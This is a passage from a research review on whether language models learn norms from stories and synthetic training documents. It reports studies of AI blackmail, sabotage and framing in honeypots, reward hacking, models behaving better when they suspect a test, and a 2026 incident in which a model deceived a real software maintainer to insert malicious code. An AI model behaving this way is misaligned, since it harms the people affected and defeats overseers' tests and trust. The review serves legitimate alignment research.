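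The researchers then trained the model on new statements with no questions to check them against, and it learned more of those marked with the reliable string. The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented news outlets that contradicted each other about various chatbots. After training, models followed the outlet that had been right more often, even about chatbots for which the training data contained no other evidence.

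Models are much worse at using an explicit warning that a text is false. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents labelled as synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models easily recognised that the documents were false when asked, but training on them still made the models more likely to treat the claims as true. Clear warnings weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. Instructing a model to pretend that the claims were true could stop it from absorbing them, but only when the training text was written as a conversation.

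A child who knows that Anansi is invented can enjoy the story without concluding that spiders talk. If the result for false documents carries over to fiction, labeling a story as fiction may do less to keep a model from absorbing its false claims than it does for a child. But ordinary fiction contains many other signs that it is fiction, and these experiments concerned facts, not norms.

Judging whether a source is accurate also differs from judging whether a teller is sincere. The models in these experiments learned which source agreed with other text. A hypocrite who correctly describes the norm of sharing would pass that test. But a child who has seen him hide his meat would be harder to persuade, because the hypocrite gives none of the credibility-enhancing displays that Henrich describes. A cruder version of the problem arose in 2016, when users deliberately taught the chatbot Tay to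 say offensive things. Leibo and colleagues note that Tay had no way to assess the users' credibility.

### Rewards and sanctions

Defenders of the analogy can also say that reinforcement learning provides the missing sanctions. When people in a camp praise some of a boy's jokes and groan at others, they may change his behaviour much as high and low scores change a model's.

But the reward changes the model directly. The training program adjusts the parameters whether or not the model has information about who scored its answers or why. A sanction usually gives a person a reason to change, but he has to decide how to respond. A man whose neighbours laugh at his boasting has to work out what they are laughing at. He may decide that they are right, that they are jealous, or that he will boast only when they can't hear him. His cousin can draw the same lesson just from hearing about the laughter.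 In reinforcement learning, one model's low score doesn't affect another model unless somebody trains the second model on it too.

The contrast is only partial. Repeated scolding can shape a child's habits without her thinking much about it, and Leibo and colleagues accept that one could redescribe their theory in terms of rewards. A model can also receive a sanction as a reason by reading about it in its prompt, as the newcomers in NormGym did. This is the closest parallel to human sanctions, but those models learned little from the sanctions others received.

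Training with rewards has not yet closed that gap. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions, then tested it on unfamiliar norms of the same general type. Its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

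### Evidence that would decide between the views

Researchers could have the group stop punishing offenders partway through a test like NormGym. A newcomer that understood the norm as something the group enforces should notice the change and become less sure that the norm is still in force, while one that had only picked up a pattern would carry on as before. The researchers could also have the group stop enforcing only a silly rule and see whether the newcomer came to doubt that the group would enforce an important one. The case for a wholly different route would be much weaker if models passed these tests and learned as readily from other agents' punishments as from their own. It would be stronger if they kept failing as they became more capable in other ways.

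Developers could test whether the narrator matters by training two copies of a model on the same tales about sharing. One copy's documents would show the narrator sharing his own food, and the other's would show him hoarding it. A child would probably take the first narrator more seriously. If the two copies later behaved alike, that would suggest that models learn from a story's content and that the narrator has little effect on what they learn.

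To test the role of common knowledge, pairs of models could play a stag hunt after each model had read a story about hunters who kept to their posts. Half the pairs would also be told that both models had read the story and that each knew the other had. If this information made no difference, even though the models could explain why it should, they would be using the story very differently from the people of Quialana. If it made them choose the stag more often, a model could use a shared story to coordinate with a partner, even though it had learned to read stories on its own.

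## Whether lessons from stories survive later training and reach new situations

Tice and colleagues' models gave better answers after training on documents about well-behaved AIs, but the tests were multiple-choice questions, many about situations the documents also described. A developer needs the lesson to last through much more training and to affect what a model does in situations nobody wrote about. Two companies tested this in 2026 and came to nearly opposite conclusions. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that such documents hardly changed how a model acted. In May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that documents and stories had made their models much less likely to blackmail people.

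### Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs

Kutasov and colleagues measured misalignment with honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, such as by blackmailing an executive, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They think Claude 4 failed such tests mainly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which it had no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar kind of task, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do.

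If so, different stories should lead to different behaviour. The researchers gave a pretrained model the text of Claude's constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by it. They trained a base model, which has only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often in the honeypots than a copy trained only on the conversations, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or situations like the tests.

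Another set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) also described the AI's thoughts and feelings. Many showed the AI in ordinary but difficult conversations with users, setting limits, keeping its self-criticism in proportion and staying calm. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection of documents that emphasised positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

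That is a big improvement, but blackmail still occurred in almost one run in five, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the stories. Blackmail kept falling as the collection of constitution documents grew to 350 million tokens, so the stories may have helped partly because they added more text. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure whether the narrated thoughts mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have done as well.

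The researchers then tested whether the effect survived reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller model, three of them already trained on documents about the constitution, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage. The detailed results are for constitution documents, so the evidence that stories alone would have a lasting effect is weaker.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

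A model may learn less from examples of good behaviour alone than from examples that also explain the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted temptation in generated scenarios much like the honeypots. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then produced new responses by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. The AI turned down the bad option in both sets of responses, but in the new set it gave more thought to the ethics. In one response, it says that its employer is judging it by an unfair measure but that altering the figures would be falsification, and it decides to object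 through proper channels. Training on the best of these sets cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

A version with 85 million tokens brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. So did 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. When the model faced temptation itself, it applied what it had learned from advising other people. People who listen to a folk tale similarly judge someone else's temptation before they face their own.

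The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The model clearly learned more from careful, principled answers than from simple refusals. But the unrevised answers presumably gave reasons too, so we can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of better answers in general.

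In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that had the same five rules and differed only in the reason given for them. One gave no reason, and another said that the model must follow the rules because the constitution assigns them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, it said that the model must not help anyone cause serious harm, because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The three copies behaved much alike, both before and after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

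This is weaker evidence against Anthropic's finding than it seems. All three copies also trained on answers from a model that had been told to think about the constitution, so even the copy without stated reasons saw examples of reasoning about rules. National advantage is also an odd reason for refusing to help someone hurt people. With only one character-training run for each constitution, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

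### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, partly by reinforcement learning. None of them had safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

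On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on good documents did best and the copy trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' study, and all three copies chose the aligned option much more often. In most of the seven chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents did about as well as each other, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did best.

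In other tests the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on good documents did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three copies were about equal on average.

OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model and so help it learn good habits during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why extra villains improved their model's behavior. But their post-training included pairs of better and worse answers, which could have taught the model to reject the villains' example. OpenAI's experiment had no safety training, so it is less clear what could have taught its models to do the same. The documents might also have made the models more likely to suspect they were being tested.

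Blackmail was an exception to the general pattern. The copy trained on good documents did best, followed by the one trained on bad documents and then the one trained on neither. Anthropic's most striking result also came from a blackmail test, so the two companies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

### Why the results differ

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
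| Training text | Stories about admirable AIs, and documents about the character and principles of Claude | Stories, papers and news reports in which an AI chooses a good or bad action |
| Amount | 14 million to 350 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Ordinary conversations, then in one experiment rewards for harmless behaviour | Example answers and rewards for solving problems, with no safety training |
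| Baseline | The same training without the documents, with blackmail in about 65% of runs | The same training without the documents, with high scores on Tice and colleagues' questions |
| Main tests | Blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime | Multiple-choice questions, chats and tasks for agents |
| Result | Large improvement that lasted | Small improvement near the training text, and none on average in tasks for agents |

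The amount of text does not explain the difference, since Anthropic saw an improvement with 14 million tokens. The baseline may explain some of it, because Anthropic chose tests that its models were known to fail, which left more room for improvement.

The later training looks more important. Anthropic rewarded models for behaviour that its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI rewarded them for correct answers. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training persists when later training does not reward the opposite behaviour. When they rewarded character-trained models for cheating on coding tasks, the models learned to cheat on those tasks. But on written tasks of a different kind, they cheated about half as often as a model without the character training.

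Later training can also weaken a lesson without contradicting it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals.

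OpenAI also thinks it may have added the documents too late. Minder and colleagues found that training on comments from a principled assistant improved models' choices in unfamiliar dilemmas only when the comments were included from the start. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to about 19 in a larger one with more training. But Anthropic also added its documents after most of pretraining, so timing cannot account for the difference between the two companies.

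Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, published in June 2026, reports mixed results. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented emails, discussion threads and papers about a Gemini with good traits. These documents helped in most tests of behaviour, while example conversations helped in all of them. The team had earlier spent many weeks without positive results, and its early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities.

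In many early documents, a character was annoyed by something Gemini did and later realised that Gemini had been right. The team suspected that this sent a muddled signal, because much of the text presented the good behaviour as a fault. They told the generating model to avoid that plot. A human storyteller might choose it because that doubt about a character gives readers a reason to keep reading.

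Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Children often have the opposite difficulty with a story, following its events but missing the moral. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a stronger example of a stated lesson that did not carry over into behavior. After training on synthetic documents, a model maintained, even in debate, that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) was compatible with being a good assistant. The researchers hoped this belief would keep a model that learned to reward hack from behaving badly in other ways, but it did not. Putting a similar message in the prompt during training largely prevented the other bad behavior.

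### What documents can settle and what examples can undo

Documents may be most useful where later training examples are ambiguous. Suppose an assistant's training conversations show it preferring cream cheese to European cheeses, which could reflect either patriotism or thrift. Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced a method, Model Spec Midtraining, that first trains the model on documents attributing the preference to one of these motives. The model then trains on the same cheese examples in both cases. The aim is to make it more patriotic or more thrifty, depending on the documents, in matters unrelated to cheese.

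Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to reproduce this with six models. To find out whether the documents changed what a model learned from the examples, they calculated

*T*(both) − *T*(documents only) − *T*(examples only) + *T*(neither),

where *T* is how strongly the model shows a trait such as patriotism. Suppose *T* is 0.2 with neither, 0.4 with only the documents, 0.3 with only the examples and 0.5 with both. The result is zero, because the documents and examples have simply added their separate effects. If *T* were 0.7 with both, the result would be 0.2, which would mean that the documents had given the examples a wider meaning. Baines and colleagues' twelve results ranged from −0.04 to 0.20. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five could have been due to chance.

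Baines and colleagues had more success reproducing a result on safety. Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported that one model, Qwen2.5-32B, misbehaved in 68 per cent of tests similar to Anthropic's. Examples of good conduct reduced this to 48 per cent, and documents followed by examples reduced it to 5 per cent. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got 67, 48 and 3 per cent. With a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the examples alone reduced the rate to 14 per cent, and adding the documents reduced it only slightly further, to 11 per cent.

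The researchers then made some of the examples contradict the principles in the documents. When 2 per cent of the examples did so, the older model's misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents and reached 65 per cent without them. When 20 per cent did so, the model misbehaved as often as if it had been trained on neither documents nor examples. The documents gave the model only limited protection against bad examples.

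In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, the documents described an invented world of sea traders in which AI clerks choose crews for voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter that assigns each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, whatever the crew charges. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the researchers later tested cases in which the cheapest crew was not the one the charter required, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

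They repeated the training with 164 examples, 2 per cent of the total, in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it could still recite the rules and said it preferred them to profit. The other examples were consistent with either following the charter or seeking profit, so only those 164 showed which the clerk preferred. If models treat training examples as evidence about the assistant's character, a few revealing examples may reasonably outweigh millions of words about clerks in general. A child who has heard many tales about generous hunters might also change her mind about hunters after watching her uncle hide his meat.

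Baines and colleagues also tested whether the lesson extended to rules missing from the examples, by leaving out two of the charter's seven clauses. A model with 110 billion parameters followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19 per cent if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that applied those clauses to particular cases with general descriptions of the same total length. This is some evidence that a model learns more from a case than from a description, though the cases were in manuals, incident reports and other office paperwork with little plot.

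Reinforcement learning weakened the lesson as well. In another model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points when the model was then trained on example answers, but by only 8 when it learned the same task through rewards, even though the rewards never favoured ignoring the charter. When the researchers let a model reason before it answered, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. These results are closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's, although most conditions had only one training run.

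### Which characters the assistant learns from

A model may retain a lesson but link it to the wrong character. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research and found that it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training seems to have associated good conduct with Claude in particular, though the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

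Minder and colleagues found the same problem in post-training. Their principled persona helped most when the example conversations were in that persona's voice. When the examples gave ordinary answers to the same requests, more of the benefit disappeared. This may be another reason OpenAI's documents had little effect, since nothing in the later training connected the assistant with the well-behaved AIs in those documents.

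Models can also learn behaviour from stories about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1 per cent of the time. The test conversations covered subjects that the stories had not, such as medicine and home wiring.

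Models also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In one set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while her body language suggests she dislikes the work. A model trained on these stories chose spreadsheet tasks less often, which supports Kutasov and colleagues' idea that narration can teach a model something that dialogue leaves out.

The assistant copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, the assistant was more likely to pick up the habit of talking about bees. If the system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters more. A story with a kind hero and a selfish villain may therefore affect the assistant mainly through the hero, if the hero is enough like the assistant. However, the researchers tested their models right after training them on the stories,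 so these habits might not survive much further training.

The Hyperstition project has produced far longer stories about good AIs. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron describes its first collection, 5,000 AI-written novels that add a helpful AI companion to old plots. He borrowed the plots because models were bad at ending their own stories at the right point. For a second collection, he planned a billion tokens of stories about benevolent beings that follow Anthropic's constitution under pressure. Researchers would then tell a model that it was one of them. Aaron did not really expect this to work.

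Stories about such a being improved the choices of Tice and colleagues' models, though less than denser documents did. Anthropic's 12,000 stories added to the benefit of its documents, even though they averaged only about 2,500 tokens. Much of their text described how the AI reached its decisions. Longer stories may add plot without teaching more of the lesson. But the two teams used different models and tests, so length may not explain the difference in their results.

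### One lesson in six versions

None of these experiments shows whether a story teaches a model more than the same content in another form. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents worked better than questions and answers, but the model was trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers. Kutasov and colleagues made a closer comparison by turning documents about the constitution into chats. The documents taught facts about the constitution better, but the format made less difference to how models answered open-ended questions about their values. Neither study compared a story with an explanation or a rule.

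An experiment could do this by writing each norm in six ways. The table uses the example norm that an AI should report any system access it still has after its permission ends.

| Form | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | An AI reports any access it keeps after its permission ends. | The rule adds that owners cannot protect a system without knowing who can enter it. |
| Exposition | An article describes how AIs report leftover access. | The article also explains how unreported access puts owners at risk. |
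| Story | An AI finds that an old password still works and tells the owner. | The narration also follows the AI as it thinks about the owner's risk and decides to tell her. |

Researchers would write a few hundred norms in all six ways and train a separate copy of a base model on each version, plus a seventh copy on unrelated text. Because a rule takes far fewer words than a story, each document would present its norm once, and researchers would add ordinary web text to make every version the same length. The main character of every story would need to be the same kind of AI, because models copy some characters more than others.

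Every copy would then go through the same later training, and the researchers should run the whole comparison with three versions of that training. One would use only ordinary conversations, one would add rewards for solving problems, as at OpenAI, and one would add rewards for harmless behaviour, as at Anthropic. They could also add a small share of examples that break the norms. The tests would range from questions close to the documents to long tasks with real tools, and would include norms that the later training did not cover.

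If narrative itself helps, the story with a reason should work better than the article with the same reason, especially in unfamiliar tasks. If reasons matter most, adding them should improve results in all three forms, and putting the reason in a story should make little difference. If models mainly need to see a norm often and clearly, the rules should work as well as any other version. If Anthropic and OpenAI got different results because of their later training, the effect of the same documents should last when later training rewards harmlessness and fade when it rewards solving problems.

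The researchers would need about 480 test runs for each model to distinguish reliably between misbehaviour rates of 22 and 15 per cent, the difference that plain examples made at Anthropic. They would also have to train each version several times, since two models trained the same way can turn out differently. With five repeats, seven versions and three kinds of later training, they would have 105 finished models.

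## Whether a model that knows a norm follows it

In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, a model sometimes quoted its charter word for word and then picked the crew that the charter ruled out. Stating a norm and following it are separate abilities, and recognising when somebody has broken it is a third. A hunter may say that hunters share meat, recognise that a man who hides a haunch under his bed has done wrong, and still hide one himself.

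Researchers can test whether a model knows a norm by asking it what people approve of, or by showing it an act and asking whether the act was wrong. To test whether the model follows the norm, they have to put it in a situation where breaking the norm would give it an advantage.

### Predicting what people approve of

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 everyday acts with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per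 cent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96 per cent.

The comparison favours the models because they estimated the average, while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the raters give an act a 3 and the other half give it a 7. The average is 5, so every rater misses it by 2 points, and a model that answers 5 is right. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge what is appropriate are reporting a shared standard. That is partly true, but people would probably have come closer if the researchers had asked them to guess the average.

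Still, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings, so it had learned a great deal about American manners from text. It also made some odd mistakes, such as rating waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, when people gave it 7.7. Different models tended to make the same mistakes.

Models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at judging which societies were stricter about a given act. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1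 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, models have the same trouble as anyone who learns about a society from its stories, which mostly leave out routine conduct. When the researchers did not name a society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to the estimates they gave for the United States.

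### Drawing the lesson from a story

A model can also state a norm by giving the moral of a story. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each version, three people each wrote a moral, making 588 in all, and several models did the same task. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled a typical person's more closely than two people's morals in the same language resembled each other. In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to people's.

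The models' morals varied less across languages than the human ones did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper take this as a sign that models flatten cultural differences, but the human morals came from hundreds of different people, and one person answering in 14 languages would probably give similar answers too. The human morals also differed only slightly more between languages than within them. The study shows that a model gives a narrower range of lessons than a large group of people does, but it is weaker evidence that culture explains the difference.

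A story can keep its lesson while its social details change. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four models write stories from 414 proverbs, using either the original proverb or a translation. The lesson mostly survived translation, but the models changed which characters acted and which held power. Someone reading for the moral might miss these changes, though readers can learn a good deal about a society's norms from whether a chief or his followers solve the problem.

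In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer norms from contrasting scenes. They started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For many of these, Claude wrote one scene in which someone has not yet acted, one in which he follows the norm and one in which he breaks it. The trained model had to state the norm behind each scene. It then supplied norms to a second, smaller model that answered users' questions. For example, a user who asks about sunscreen may also need to know what clothing people expect in the place she is visiting.

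The share of the smaller model's answers that reflected a relevant norm rose from 52 to 77 per cent when it was given norms from the specially trained larger model. Norms from the larger model before that training raised the share to 73 per cent, while having the smaller model reason before answering raised it only to 58. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the larger model's knowledge, rather than from knowledge the smaller model already had but failed to use. Human judges checked 50 of the questions and found that the larger model did about as well with three examples in its prompt as with the special training.

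### Recognising a breach

Models can usually tell that an act breaks a norm, but they are worse at judging how people would react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that open-source models rate breaches as more wrong than people do, while most closed models come close to human ratings. The open-source models also overestimated how often onlookers would feel angry, by up to 27 per cent. Overall, the models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did. When a group of Ju/'hoansi criticised an offender, at least one person present usually stayed out of it. Perhaps people write more about confrontations than about occasions when everyone let something pass, so that models learn too little about restraint.

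Judging a breach is harder when the victim has a bad reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes 43,200 prompts in which 21 models had to judge someone good or bad after he helped or refused to help another person. All but one model generally approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing. When the other person was bad, the models disagreed, particularly about whether refusing was acceptable. This disagreement matters because reputation sustains cooperation better when people excuse such refusals.

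### Early systems that learned norms from stories

Before language models could hold a conversation, researchers had to build a separate step to get a machine from knowing a norm to acting on it. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values of the culture that told them. Their system, Quixote, collected stories that members of the public had written about a situation and turned them into a reward function, a rule for scoring an agent's actions. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) tested the system in a simulated bank robbery. The agent learned by trial and error which actions scored well, without using the stories directly.

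In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a described act was more like Goofus or Gallant, the two boys in the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves as a child should, so the examples come already labeled. According to *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020), the program also did well on science-fiction plots, which are very different from the comic. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) added the task of naming the principle that each act kept or broke.

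Such a program can recognise a breach but does not act itself. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used its judgements to shape the behaviour of agents that learned from rewards in text-based environments. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a quest by theft and 8 for finishing it honestly. If the program's judgement subtracts 3 points for theft, honesty becomes the better choice. If the penalty is only 1 point, the agent will steal, although the program recognises theft equally well in both cases. Today one language model can describe norms, judge breaches and act, but its ability to describe and judge does not guarantee that it will follow the norms when it acts.

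### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into computer systems. It gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer. The attempt caused no real harm.

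AISI had set up the tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, which may have pushed models towards more extreme methods. According to the news site Cyber Daily, AISI also said of instructions not to deceive people that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. People rely on norms to cover what instructions leave out, so omitting these instructions was a fair test of whether the model had a norm against deception.

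Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character who was part of the test. If it believed this, it may have had the right norm but been mistaken about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested how it would behave with better information. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation that could not hurt anyone or asked it about its situation.

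With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside its task, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

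People's stated beliefs about right conduct often predict their actions poorly too, and people are good at finding excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 did something similar, which they call motivated reasoning. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often the longer it had worked on the task.

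An honest but careless reasoner should make mistakes in both directions, so the model's one-sided mistakes are fairly good evidence of bias. They do not show that the model was aware of making excuses. Anthropic found the same bias, along with recklessness in pursuing a task, when it investigated similar incidents of its own.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason found in its private reasoning.

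| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
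| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 followed the norm in every scenario but mostly gave the wrong reason for doing so. A model that holds back because an attack looks too difficult may go ahead once it becomes more capable, just as a hunter who shares his meat only because he can't hide it may stop sharing once he has somewhere to hide it. However, the scenarios all concerned computer security, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

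### What rewarding a loophole teaches

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours finishing the task may explain the excuses, though they had little information about how the companies trained the models. Reinforcement learning can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and an automatic check tests it on five lists. A program that just stores the five correct answers gets full marks. Training then makes this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, more likely. In July 2026 AISI reported that it found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

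In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, models rewarded for cheating at coding also cheated on written tasks of a different kind. A fake sorting program, like insecure code, is evidence about the assistant's character, so rewarding it may strengthen a general habit of taking shortcuts.

Developers can change what a model learns from examples of cheating without changing the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on such examples but added an instruction to each prompt that requested the cheating, such as telling the model to write code that only passes the tests. They removed the instruction after training. The models learned to solve coding problems but cheated much less than models trained on the same answers without the instruction. The method also worked in the other three settings they tried. One used mathematics problems in which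 the user's guess was always right, which could teach a model to agree with users even when they are wrong.

Wichers and colleagues attribute this to how much the model still has to learn. Suppose that without the instruction a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 5 per cent. The formula used in pretraining gives that answer a penalty of 3.0, so training pushes the model strongly towards cheating. If the instruction raises the probability to 80 per cent, the penalty is only 0.22 and training pushes the model only weakly. Consistent with this, instructions that made the original model cheat more tended to protect it better, and irrelevant changes to the prompt protected it much less.

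One exception is that some instructions protected a pretrained model even though they had not made it cheat before training, so there was still plenty of pressure to learn to cheat. Wichers and colleagues think this model was poor at following instructions. But the instructions may also have worked by giving an innocent reason for the answer, as a script does for a child playing a bully in a school play, and this explanation fits the exception better.

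Such permission has drawbacks. Developers have to know about a loophole before they can mention it, and in some cases the training made models more willing to follow harmful instructions. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Wichers and colleagues tested the method only in training on example answers, not in training with rewards, though they cite other work that used it successfully during reinforcement learning. The method limits what a model learns from a bad example, but it doesn't train the model to follow a norm when there is an advantage in breaking it.

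### Behaving well when someone may be watching

People behave better when they think they are being watched. The Ik hunted alone so that nobody could ask for a share, and people who believed in gods who knew what they did and punished wrongdoing were somewhat fairer to strangers. A model's closest equivalent to concern for its reputation is the suspicion that it is being tested, since developers may retrain it or delay its release if it does badly.

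In the 100 scenarios, only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs included the thought that the task might be a test of alignment. The later Claude models, which attacked far less often, raised this possibility much more. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning of individual runs and found that models that suspected a test generally did not attack, so they cannot tell whether the newer models have better norms or are better at recognising a test. AISI reached a similar conclusion about other models that had refused less often to help with safety research.

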